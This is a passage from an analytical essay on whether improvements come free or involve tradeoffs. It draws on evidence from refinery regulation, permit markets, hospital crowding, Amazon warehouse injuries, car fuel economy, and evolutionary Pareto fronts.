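The best-known evidence for the strong version comes from oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air-pollution rules in the United States. In *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, a 1998 working paper published in a journal in 2001, Berman and Bui compared these refineries with those in the rest of the country between 1979 and 1992. They identified 11 local rules that affected the Los Angeles refineries. Each rule led to about $3 million of investment per refinery when it took effect and about $5 million more when regulators tightened it.

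This spending was about 2% of the refineries' output, so if it had produced nothing useful to them, it should have reduced their productivity by about 2 percentage points. Berman and Bui measured total factor productivity with unusually detailed data on physical quantities, because crude oil makes up most of a refinery's materials. Their index for the local refineries fell from 1.09 in 1982 to 1.07 in 1987, then rose to 1.10 in 1992. Refineries nationwide became less productive over the decade, so the local ones gained 5 percentage points relative to the national average.

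This evidence is weaker than it looks. The local index rose by only 1 point between 1982 and 1992, so most of the relative gain comes from the decline elsewhere, which may have had causes unrelated to the rules. The gain also has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Berman and Bui point out that a gain would have to reach an absurdly large 13 or 14 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The data therefore can't distinguish a valuable improvement from no effect, or even from a moderate loss.

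Plant managers and engineers gave accounts in interviews that make a real gain more plausible. They described redesigning their processes to meet the rules, for example by burning waste gases to generate electricity, and mentioned burners that emit less nitrogen oxide. Critics had cited nitrogen oxides as an example of a binding tradeoff, because efficient combustion often produces more of them. Porter and van der Linde had dismissed this as an anomaly that better technology might remove.

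If the new equipment was profitable, other refineries had a reason to copy it. Berman and Bui suggest that these refineries were waiting because they did not know how well the equipment would work or what rules they would face, and because pollution equipment is expensive to replace. Waiting can be sensible for each refinery even if the equipment later turns out to be profitable for all of them.

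### National air rules and plant productivity

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million annual observations of American plants from 1972 to 1993. They found that stricter air-quality rules were associated with about 2.6% lower total factor productivity among polluting plants that stayed open.

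This figure understates the loss because it omits plants that closed because of the rules, and because price rises inflate the measured productivity of those that stayed open. After correcting for both, Greenstone and colleagues estimate a loss of 4.8%, with a cost of about $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits in the period. Rules on carbon monoxide, however, seem to have raised measured productivity, especially in refineries, which fits the Los Angeles result.

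On a logarithmic scale, a loss of 4.8% is about a tenth of the productivity gap between plants at the 25th and 75th percentiles in 1987. So even if measurement errors account for much of that gap, many regulated plants probably had enough slack to offset the loss from the rules, but on average they did not use it. A plant with poor routines can respond to an air pollution rule by installing a scrubber without changing its routines.

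Productivity figures count the labour and equipment that a plant devotes to cleaner air as inputs, but leave cleaner air out of the output, so the 4.8% loss does not mean that the rules wasted resources. The loss is better understood as productivity given up in exchange for cleaner air, which may be well worthwhile if the air improves people's health enough. Palmer and colleagues similarly write that environmental programmes must justify their costs by their benefits to society.

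*Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity* studied American paper mills and oil refineries using data envelopment analysis, which compares each plant with the best observed performance. Some of its models included pollution. Pollution control lowered productivity in both industries between 1974 and 2000. The losses were substantial and slowly shrank, but they did not become gains. The decline in losses is consistent with firms learning to comply more cheaply.

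In a meta-analysis, Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled estimates of how environmental regulation affects competitiveness and found that most were not statistically significant in either direction. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for single firms or industries. These results are evidence against large gains or losses being typical, but they don't prove that regulation usually costs nothing, because a moderate gain or loss may still yield an insignificant estimate, as the refineries show.

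### Markets for pollution permits

A permit market caps total pollution and lets firms trade the right to emit. Porter and van der Linde favour such markets because firms can choose their own methods and are rewarded for improvements beyond any fixed standard. Markets can also remove slack that no firm could remove alone. Suppose one plant can cut pollution for $10 a tonne and another for $30. A rule that makes each of them cut one tonne costs $40. If the second plant instead pays the first to cut both tonnes, the same reduction costs $20, although neither plant was wasteful.

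The European Union has run a large carbon market since 2005. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) compared regulated firms with similar unregulated ones in the market's early years and found lower emissions without a significant fall in profits. Some firms may have found savings, but profits may also have held up because governments gave away many of the early permits, which protected existing firms from much of the cost. According to Ambec and colleagues, free permits can also help existing firms by making it relatively more expensive for new competitors to enter.

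An experiment in Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, gives clearer evidence on emissions and costs. Greenstone and colleagues (2025) worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign plants either to a new market for particulate emissions or to the existing rules. Plants in the market emitted less. The researchers also estimated that trading made any given reduction cheaper, although plants still had to spend a little more in total to reach the lower level of emissions. The result supports the broader idea behind the narrow version, that flexible rules work better, but it doesn't support the strong version.

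### Two experiments on "free" energy savings

Energy should be the easiest place to find savings that harm nothing, because anyone who uses less energy also pays less. Two field experiments tested whether such savings exist, with opposite results.

Gosnell, List and Metcalfe worked with captains at the airline Virgin Atlantic. Captains influence fuel use by deciding how much fuel to load, how to fly the route and whether to switch off an engine while taxiing. The researchers told the captains that they were monitoring fuel use, and gave some captains feedback on their performance, personal targets, or donations to charity for meeting the targets. The captains saved fuel without new aircraft, by giving more attention to a task they already knew how to do. Because letters and feedback cost very little, the airline cut its carbon emissions at a negative cost. The airline already had a strong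 financial reason to save fuel, so these savings are good evidence of slack in a competitive industry.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram studied a programme in Michigan that insulated and sealed low-income families' homes for free. Engineering models had predicted that the savings on energy bills would exceed the cost of the work. The researchers randomly encouraged some families to apply and compared their energy use with that of other families. The actual savings fell far short of both the predictions and the cost. Families did not appear to be keeping their homes much warmer, so extra heating can't explain most of the shortfall.

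The difference may arise partly because captains could change their habits almost at once, while every insulated house needed materials and labour. Unlike Porter and van der Linde's cases, both experiments measured savings against a comparison group instead of relying on engineers' or companies' own estimates.

Engineers' estimates of free energy savings often omit some direct and indirect costs. According to *The costs of “costless” climate mitigation*, by Kotchen and co-authors, this is why people adopt energy-saving investments less often than the estimates predict. Broad economic studies may instead overstate the cost of climate policy, so the paper suggests that the true cost may lie between the two.

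### How often environmental gains are free

Free gains exist, but they seem to be a minority of environmental improvements. The clearest examples are changes in habits, such as the captains', and process redesigns, such as Dow's. Researchers who studied whole industries instead of successful projects usually found a net cost or no clear effect. The precise share is unknown because nobody has drawn a random sample of environmental improvements and measured the full costs and savings of each.

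Cheap environmental gains are probably much more common than free ones, and firms tend to overestimate the cost of a rule before it takes effect. In a study of paper mills that Porter and van der Linde cite, compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 a tonne, while the industry had predicted $16.40. Before the American market for sulphur dioxide permits opened, analysts expected early prices of $300 to $600 a tonne or more, but actual prices were around $170 to $250. Some forecasters had an interest in high estimates, and others assumed that firms would only add equipment to their existing processes.

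## Hospitals, ferries and warehouses: safety under pressure for output

A ferry company that shortens its time in port benefits the same day, but any loss of safety may not show for years, because most voyages end well even when the crew skips a precaution. Managers can therefore easily leave safety out of what they measure, even when everyone values it.

### Three limits on how people work

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen explained how pressure for output can end in disaster. He had spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

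Rasmussen pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which he compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

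The safety boundary differs from a Pareto frontier in that a crew can cross it, often without knowing where it is, while no system can go beyond its frontier. Dangerous systems usually have several defences, so one can lapse without any visible effect. How close one person is to an accident then depends on whether other people have let their own defences lapse.

Suppose three crew members each check that a ferry's doors are closed before it sails. Each forgets once in 100 sailings, independently of the others, and the ferry sails 2,000 times a year.

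| People checking | Chance that all forget | Average time between sailings with open doors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 18 days |

Dropping one check makes the ferry 100 times more likely to sail with its doors open, yet the company still has an 82% chance of going a year without an incident. A manager who dropped the check to save time would probably conclude that it was unnecessary, and might then drop another.

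### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen diagrammed how decisions made at different times by people in several organizations led to the disaster.

Some of these decisions made the ship less stable. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry took on too many passengers. Other decisions changed how the ship docked. Managers transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to follow a different procedure. The crew also worked under time pressure, and their working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts.

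The extra passengers and the time pressure fit the push for efficiency that Rasmussen described, and the shortcuts fit the push for less effort. He argued that each decision-maker was trying to cut costs in their own area and couldn't see how the decisions would combine. The final mistake therefore mattered less than it seemed, because without it another mistake would probably have caused an accident later.

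The diagram is good evidence that the *Herald* was close to the safety boundary. It is weaker evidence that the company had drifted there, because it does not show the size of each change or how the safety margin shrank over the years.

### Why the last few per cent of output can be so expensive

The harm from working closer to a limit often starts small and then rises steeply, as waiting times do in a queue. Suppose one doctor treats patients one at a time. Patients arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the doctor can treat an average of μ an hour. The doctor's utilization, *u* = λ/μ, is the share of time the doctor is busy. In the simplest model, treatment times vary as randomly as the gaps between arrivals.

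Let *p*<sub>n</sub> be the share of time that *n* patients are present. In the long run, the number of patients rises from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back, so λ*p*<sub>n</sub> = μ*p*<sub>n+1</sub>. Each share is therefore *u* times the one before. Since the shares add up to 1, *p*<sub>n</sub> = (1 − *u*)*u*<sup>n</sup>, and the average number of patients present is *u*/(1 − *u*). The last column assumes that treatment takes 15 minutes on average.

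| Utilization | Average number of patients present | Average time from arrival to end of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 25 hours |

Raising utilization from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the average number of patients, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds five. A manager who has raised utilization from 50% to 80% without much trouble has little warning of how sharply that number will rise over the next 15 points.

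The doctor's idle time keeps waits short, so it is not slack in the sense of waste. But a clinic can sometimes shorten waits without treating fewer patients or hiring anyone. Two doctors with separate queues, each busy 95% of the time, have an average of 38 patients between them, counting those being treated. If they share a single queue, the average falls to about 19.5, because neither doctor is ever idle while a patient waits for the other. So the clinic with separate queues has slack, even though its doctors are almost always busy.

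### Full wards in German hospitals

In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) tested whether deaths rise in a similar way when hospitals fill up. They studied 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Each had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia.

The number of usable beds is hard to establish, so the researchers used each department's highest midnight patient count as its capacity. For each patient's first seven days in hospital, they recorded the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far.

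Kuntz and colleagues estimated that the risk of death starts to rise at 92.5% occupancy (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Occupancy had no statistically significant effect below that level, but the risk rose steeply above it. They attribute 78 deaths to occupancy above the threshold, which about 17% of patients experienced. Those deaths were 1.8% of all deaths in the sample, but 14.4% of the 541 deaths among the patients exposed.

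Raw death rates made full wards look misleadingly safe. About 3.8% of patients exposed to a full ward died within the week, compared with 5.5% of the others, because patients who died early had little time to be exposed. The researchers therefore compared patients on the same day of their stay and controlled for age, other illnesses, season and department.

Doctors in a full ward may also send healthier patients home early, which leaves sicker patients behind and makes crowding look deadlier than it is. Two corrections for this gave almost the same threshold. But the study had no data on daily staffing, and busy days may differ from quiet ones in other ways it could not measure. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The confidence interval for how steeply deaths rise above the threshold runs from about half to one and a half times the estimate.

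Kuntz and colleagues attribute the threshold to a hospital using up its reserves as it fills. At first, managers call in temporary staff and postpone planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and give priority to the sickest patients. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners even with very ill patients, and stress leads them to make more mistakes.

If this explanation is right, extra patients do harm even when occupancy is well below 92.5%. Nurses get less rest and other patients wait longer for their operations, but the death rate doesn't capture either effect, so the hospital has less slack than it appears to have.

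The hospitals did have some slack, however. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that sharing capacity between hospitals within about 30 kilometres of each other would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths without adding any beds. The calculation leaves out the cost of moving patients, and competing hospitals may not want to cooperate.

Adding 1% to capacity would have prevented 21 of the deaths. With permanent staff, this would cost about €1.37 million per life saved. Departments exceeded the threshold on only 4% of days, so bringing in the extra doctors and nurses just on those days would reduce the cost to €0.79 million per life saved. Neither figure includes benefits to patients with other conditions.

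### Safety inspections in California

If firms had no slack, making work safer would reduce output or employment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, looked for such losses in California, where regulators randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or complaint, when injuries might fall anyway.

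Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work. The researchers found no effect on employment or wages and no fall in sales or credit ratings. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that the inspected firms did slightly better on sales, employment and survival.

The inspections may still have had a cost too small to detect, and a firm can pay for safety out of profits without losing sales or jobs. But lower compensation costs benefit employers as well as workers, so at least some of these firms probably had slack and could have improved safety earlier, just as the Indian weaving mills could have improved their management earlier.

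Inspections may work partly by showing managers hazards they had overlooked. Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the safety boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He thought this could also raise output, because a firm that knows where the boundary is doesn't need as wide a margin.

### Speed and injuries at Amazon

Amazon tracks how many items its warehouse workers handle each hour and automatically issues warnings to some of the slowest. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee under Senator Bernie Sanders, claims that this pressure injures workers and that Amazon knows it. The staff interviewed 135 workers but received only 285 documents from the company.

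The most detailed evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study of why the company's injury rate fell 40% below its 2019 level early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The team analysed 28 weeks of records covering about 423,000 employees and found that injuries were more common among people who worked faster. They also found that in some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. They estimated that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the chance of a reported injury by 15%.

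During the pandemic, Amazon had suspended warnings for slowness and allowed more time off. The team recommended keeping both policies, but, according to the committee, senior leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing work or deliveries.

The team then calculated that workers who collect items from the shelves could pick up to 341 an hour instead of 282, an increase of 21%, without more injuries. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to raise the measured goods while holding the omitted ones steady. The faster pace would have required 26% more staffing and a more than 600% increase in unpaid time off. The plan would have used the whole benefit of those changes to increase speed, without reducing injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted it.

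Amazon replied that it never used Project Soteria and that its own economists had found the analysis flawed. It also reported that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing absence from work fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. It attributes the extra speed to keeping products closer to customers and handling them fewer times, not to pushing people harder. In Washington state, a judge heard six weeks of testimony and cancelled safety citations against the company, ruling that regulators had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

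Both sides could be partly right. In terms of the Y model, a better delivery network increases the resources available for both speed and safety, but at any given time a worker who has to move faster may still be more likely to get hurt. The company's overall injury rate could therefore fall even if each worker still faces a tradeoff between speed and safety.

Project Soteria doesn't prove causation either. Demand, staffing and working conditions all changed during the pandemic, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one policy. A worker who is already in pain may also slow down, receive a warning, and report the injury only afterwards, which would make the warning look like the cause of the injury.

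The two sides also disagree about the injury figures. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own average about 1,400. The committee also alleges that Amazon's first-aid staff delay referrals to outside doctors, which keeps some injuries out of the official record. Amazon denies this. If the allegation is true, the recorded injury rate understates how many people get hurt.

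Crowding may matter in these warehouses as it does in hospitals. The Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024), an earlier report from the same investigation, describes them as especially dangerous during the holiday season and the annual Prime Day sale, when orders surge. But a warehouse that hires many inexperienced workers for a busy period might have more injuries even if nobody had to work faster.

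The main proposal in Congress is the Warehouse Worker Protection Act. According to Senator Markey's office (2024), it would ban dangerous speed quotas and require companies to tell workers their quotas. Markey and three other senators introduced it in May 2024, and a bipartisan version followed in September. By the time of the committee's December report, four states had laws requiring warehouses to disclose their quotas.

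### Is drift a tested theory?

The German study supports the idea that pressure can do little visible harm up to a point and a great deal beyond it. It doesn't test whether organizations drift towards that point, because it didn't track hospitals' safety margins over many years.

Rasmussen's evidence for drift comes mainly from investigations of disasters, including the *Herald*, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India. Investigators will find cost-cutting and skipped precautions after a disaster, but they might find just as much at companies that never had an accident. Rasmussen made a similar argument against blaming accidents on human error. He wrote that people rarely follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke one.

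He also cited studies in which drivers offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes by changing how they drove. These studies are better evidence that people use up safety margins, because they don't start from a disaster. However, they cover individual drivers, not companies under commercial pressure.

Some organizations seem to resist drift. Rasmussen described research on American aircraft carriers, whose crews work at high speed in dangerous conditions but stay reliable by constantly learning and by having people duplicate each other's work. Warships don't face commercial competition, so they may find it easier to resist drift than a ferry company does. But if Amazon's figures are accurate, a company under strong pressure for speed has also become safer.

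Rasmussen's model can accommodate these cases, because safety efforts may outweigh the pressure for output. But unless someone measures both in advance, the model fits an organization whether it becomes safer or more dangerous. To test the model, researchers would need to choose companies before any accident, record skipped checks and overdue maintenance for several years, and see whether safety margins shrink faster where commercial pressure is stronger. Rasmussen reports no such test, so drift is a plausible explanation of some disasters but not an established law of how organizations behave.

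Pressure for output can also harm safety without drift. In Rasmussen's account, decision-makers cannot see the danger they are jointly creating. But if the Senate committee is right, Amazon's leaders had an estimate of how speed affected injuries and chose speed anyway. Making the boundary more visible would then not have been enough.

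## Cars: engine technology spent on power and weight

Carmakers have improved the petrol engine steadily for fifty years. In its annual report on new American cars and light trucks, EPA (2026) calculates that engines of model year 2024 burned over 70% less fuel per unit of horsepower than those of 1975. Yet the average new vehicle's fuel economy fell from 22.0 miles per gallon in 1987 to 19.3 in 2004. Better technology moved the frontier outward, as the new machine did in the workshop, but for most of two decades carmakers used the gains to make vehicles more powerful and heavier.

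### Separating technical progress from choice

A carmaker with a better engine can sell a car that uses less fuel, or one that uses the same amount but is faster or heavier. Fuel economy alone therefore doesn't show how far the technology has advanced. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, separated technical progress from these choices with data on nearly all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. (Light trucks are pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles, or SUVs.) His basic equation is

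ln(miles per gallon) = *T*<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> ln(weight) + β<sub>2</sub> ln(horsepower) + β<sub>3</sub> ln(torque) + controls + error.

Torque is an engine's turning force, which matters most for towing. The controls include gearbox type, manufacturer and whether the engine burns diesel. The year effect *T*<sub>t</sub> is a separate constant for each year that measures how much further vehicles of that year go on a gallon than vehicles of the same weight and power in 1980, so it tracks technical progress. The coefficients β measure the trade-offs between fuel economy and the other attributes. Because every quantity is a logarithm, each coefficient is roughly the percentage change in fuel economy that goes with a 1% increase in that attribute.

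| Change | Fuel economy of cars | Fuel economy of light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less weight | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| 10% less horsepower | +2.6% | +0.7% |
| 10% less torque | +0.5% | +3.0% |

The effects of torque in cars and horsepower in trucks are too uncertain to tell apart from zero with much confidence.

Car technology improved by an average of 1.87% a year. A carmaker could use a typical year's progress to raise fuel economy by about 1.9%, or it could keep fuel economy constant and increase horsepower by about 7% or weight by 4.5%.

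Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen nearly 60% from 1980 to 2006 if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose about 15%, or only 5% according to EPA's estimates of real-world driving, which use a different method. Over the same period, average weight rose 26% and horsepower rose 107%, according to The Truth About Cars' *MIT Professor Put Cars on a Diet* (2012).

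### What less power would have bought

The average car model on sale in 1980 weighed 3,042 pounds and had 111 horsepower. By 2006 the averages were 3,455 pounds and 247 horsepower, and torque had risen from 226 to 330 pound-feet. Returning the 2006 car to the 1980 figures would multiply its fuel economy by

(3,042/3,455)<sup>−0.419</sup> × (111/247)<sup>−0.262</sup> × (226/330)<sup>−0.045</sup> ≈ 1.055 × 1.234 × 1.017 ≈ 1.32.

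| Car | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|
| Average 1980 model | 22.9 |
| Average 2006 model | 27.1 |
| 2006 model with 1980 weight | 28.6 |
| 2006 model with 1980 horsepower and torque | 34.0 |
| 2006 model with 1980 weight, horsepower and torque | 35.9 |

The last car goes 57% further on a gallon than the 1980 model, close to Knittel's overall estimate. Most of the forgone fuel economy went into power, and much less went into extra weight. Over 10,000 miles, the actual 2006 car burns about 90 gallons more than the lighter, less powerful version would.

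Buyers also moved from cars to light trucks, which use more fuel. Between 1980 and 2004 the average new car's fuel economy rose by about 20% and the average new truck's by 16%, but the average for all new vehicles rose by less than 6.5% because trucks grew from about 20% of sales to over half.

### Why carmakers chose power and size

Knittel reports that the price of petrol, adjusted for inflation, fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004, so buyers had less reason to pay for fuel economy.

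The law also required little further improvement in fuel economy. Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum for the average fuel economy of each manufacturer's new vehicles. The standard for cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, but did not rise between 1990 and the time of Knittel's study. Trucks had a lower standard, so as buyers switched to trucks, the average requirement for the whole market stayed near its 1983 level.

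Watten and Anderson (2025), in *Attribute Production and Biased Technical Change in Automobiles*, used data on American households from 1995 to 2017 to estimate how much technical change, fuel prices and buyers' demand each contributed to changes in fuel economy, size and acceleration. Technical change improved all three. Rising fuel prices pushed carmakers towards fuel economy, but surging demand for size and acceleration offset the effect.

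Fuel prices and standards may also affect how fast the frontier moves. Knittel estimates that cars progressed fastest in the early 1980s, at about 3.5% a year, when fuel was expensive and standards were rising. Across the period, faster progress was associated with higher fuel prices and, less reliably, with rising standards. He warns against reading too much into this pattern, which is based on only 26 annual observations.

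### Goods that buyers did not pay for

Buyers valued the extra power and weight, so they were not simply a loss. Drivers also pay for their own fuel, so fuel economy was never entirely an omitted good. The omitted goods are mainly those that affect other people, namely lower emissions and the safety of other road users.

Burning more petrol releases more carbon dioxide, and Knittel notes that the price of petrol did not include the cost of climate change. Omitted goods can also conflict with each other, and cleaner air came partly at the expense of fuel economy. Knittel estimates that a diesel car goes about a quarter further on a gallon than a similar petrol car, but diesels almost disappeared from new American cars, largely because the government tightened its limits on soot.

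The risk to other road users comes partly from differences in weight. If two vehicles of masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> approach head-on at a combined speed *v* and crumple together, their total momentum stays the same, so the first vehicle's speed changes by *v* × *m*<sub>2</sub>/(*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>). At a combined 60 miles per hour, two equally heavy vehicles each undergo a change of 30. If a 3,500-pound saloon meets a 5,200-pound pickup, the saloon's speed changes by about 36 and the pickup's by about 24. The additional weight protects the people in the pickup at the expense of those in the saloon. (Real injuries also depend on the design of both vehicles.)

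According to the EPA, the average new pickup weighed slightly less than the average new saloon or estate car in 1975, but about 1,700 pounds more in 2024.

### After the standards tightened

The government adopted stricter standards in 2007 and tightened them again soon afterwards. EPA's figures for the average new vehicle show a different pattern after 2004.

| Model year | Miles per gallon | Horsepower | Weight (pounds) |
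|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.1 | 137 | 4,060 |
| 1980 | 19.2 | 104 | 3,228 |
| 2004 | 19.3 | about 210 | 4,111 |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 258 | 4,354 |
| 2024, without plug-in vehicles | 25.6 | 245 | 4,282 |

In the late 1970s carmakers improved fuel economy partly by making cars lighter and less powerful. From 1980 to 2004 horsepower doubled and fuel economy barely changed. Since 2004 fuel economy has risen 41%, horsepower 23% and weight 6%.

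Knittel's coefficients for cars, applied to these averages, suggest that only about 2% of the technological progress between 1980 and 2004 went into fuel economy. Between 2004 and 2024 the share was about 83%, even excluding plug-in vehicles. These shares are rough because the averages include trucks, which the coefficients don't cover, and the trade-offs they measure may have changed since 2006.

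The timing doesn't prove that the standards caused the change. Fuel prices rose by over 70% between 2004 and 2008, before most of the new requirements took effect. Klier and Linn (2016), in *The effect of vehicle fuel economy standards on technology adoption*, tested the standards' effect more directly, using recent changes to the standards in the United States and Europe. They found that stricter standards made carmakers adopt fuel-saving technology faster and use more of it for fuel economy, at the expense of horsepower and torque.

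Watten and Anderson, by contrast, conclude that efficiency standards were "largely ineffective". The two findings may be compatible. American standards were flat for much of the period from 1995 to 2017, so they could have had little influence on the long-run trend even if each increase affected the next generation of cars. Power can also keep rising under a strict standard, but more slowly than it would without one.

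Watten and Anderson also estimate that meeting tighter standards costs carmakers four times as much if they rely on technology alone as it does if they can also adjust other attributes. Carmakers can therefore comply more cheaply by giving up some size or acceleration, which buyers would notice.

### American standards in 2026

In February 2026 EPA finalized a rule that eliminated its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's separate fuel economy (CAFE) standards remain in law, but in July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero. Carmakers therefore face much weaker legal pressure to use new technology for fuel economy.

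The available figures are too early to show the effect. EPA's preliminary estimates for model year 2025 put fuel economy at a record 28.1 miles per gallon, horsepower at 264, and weight at 4,441 pounds, but carmakers designed these vehicles before the repeal. The years from 1987 to 2004 suggest that if fuel is cheap and buyers' tastes don't change, more of the next improvements will go into power and size.

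*EPA Report* (2026), a press release from the campaign group the Center for Biological Diversity, attributes most of the recent improvement to emissions standards that the government has now repealed. EPA's figures show that plug-in vehicles were important, but they don't show why carmakers built them. Of the 14 largest manufacturers, 13 improved their average fuel economy between 2019 and 2024. Without plug-ins, the average fell for seven of those 13. Toyota made the largest gain, 3.3 miles per gallon, and improved a great deal even without plug-ins, partly by building more hybrids.

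### Does the regression find the frontier?

Knittel's equation describes the average vehicle on sale, while the frontier is the best that carmakers could build. If every manufacturer wasted the same share of its potential each year, the year effects would still track the frontier. But if weaker manufacturers were catching up with stronger ones, part of the measured progress would come from using up slack. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2009), an earlier version of the study, found that Honda made the most fuel-efficient cars for their weight and power, and that American manufacturers lost ground over time. As with Farrell's index, some of these differences between manufacturers may reflect attributes missing from the data.

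Carmakers also choose weight and power. If they put their best technology into their most powerful models, those models will use less fuel than their power would otherwise require, and the regression will understate the effect of power on fuel economy. Knittel assumes this problem is small. His estimates changed little when he compared only models from the same manufacturer, but that doesn't rule out differences in technology among a single manufacturer's models.

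Carmakers may also have spent more on each engine, which would look like technical progress in the data. Knittel checked this by adding vehicle prices to the equation, since more expensive technology should raise a vehicle's price. The 2006 year effect for cars fell only from 0.511 to 0.483. He also estimated progress by matching each 2006 vehicle with the four most similar vehicles from 1980, which gave 0.477 for cars and 0.682 for trucks.

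The exact amount of progress is less certain than these checks suggest. The 2009 version put the possible gain in fuel economy at nearly 50%. *Trends in Technical Efficiency Trade-Offs for the U.S. Light Vehicle Fleet* (2007) reports that earlier estimates ranged from 1% to nearly 4% a year. Knittel also compares his result with that of Lutsey and Sperling, who calculated that fuel economy would have risen 12% between 1987 and 2004 if size and acceleration had stayed constant. His own estimates imply about 22%. Fuel economy actually fell over those years, so the main finding, that much of the progress went into other attributes, doesn't depend on the exact rate.

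### Electric cars change the exchange rates

The coefficients describe vehicles with combustion engines, and electric motors work differently. An electric motor delivers its full torque from a standstill and can be very powerful without using much more energy in ordinary driving. EPA finds that more horsepower goes with lower fuel economy among petrol cars and hybrids, but finds no clear relationship among battery-electric cars. Tesla's vehicles averaged 420 horsepower in 2024 and went 117 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. Subaru's averaged 191 horsepower and 28.7 miles per gallon. (The electric figure leaves out energy lost in generating the electricity.)

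Electric drive has therefore greatly weakened the conflict between power and fuel economy, but not the one between weight and fuel economy. Batteries are heavy, so electric cars usually weigh more than similar petrol cars, and a heavier electric car probably still uses more energy than a lighter one. The extra weight also makes collisions worse for people in lighter vehicles. So far, though, the EPA attributes much more of the rise in average weight to the shift from saloons to SUVs than to batteries.

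An expanded frontier makes it possible to improve every good at once, but it does not determine which goods will improve. Even a policy aimed at one good may improve others instead. Watten and Anderson estimate that if the government subsidized fuel-saving technology, half of the gain in efficiency would go into other attributes, because carmakers would use the better technology to give buyers more of what they want.

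## Organisms: natural selection and competing tasks

Natural selection has been improving organisms for far longer than engineers have been improving cars. A mutation that helps with one task and harms no other tends to spread, so selection should already have made most improvements of this kind, just as John Wentworth expects managers to have done in factories. If any real system is on its Pareto frontier, a species that has lived in stable surroundings for a long time is a good candidate. However, selection can act only on mutations that occur, and it does not favor abilities that make no difference to survival or reproduction.

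### A line for two tasks, a triangle for three

In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, Shoval and colleagues (2012) work out where species should lie if selection has brought them all to the frontier. They treat each species as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, such as beak length. Each task has a single best combination of traits, called its *archetype*, and performance at the task falls with distance from it. Doing better at any task raises fitness, but how much each task matters depends on the habitat.

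Suppose there are two traits and two tasks, with archetypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A species at (4, 3) is 5 units from one archetype and about 6.7 from the other. The point (4, 0), on the line between the archetypes, is only 4 and 6 units away, so a species there does better at both tasks. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it shortens both distances. On the line, moving closer to one archetype means moving away from the other, so a species can get better at one task only by getting worse at the other.

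With three tasks, the frontier is the triangle that has the archetypes as its corners. For a species outside the triangle, the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three corners. Every point *x* inside it is a weighted average of the corners *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub>, with positive weights θ<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1. Therefore

θ<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *x*) + θ<sub>2</sub>(*a*<sub>2</sub> − *x*) + θ<sub>3</sub>(*a*<sub>3</sub> − *x*) = 0,

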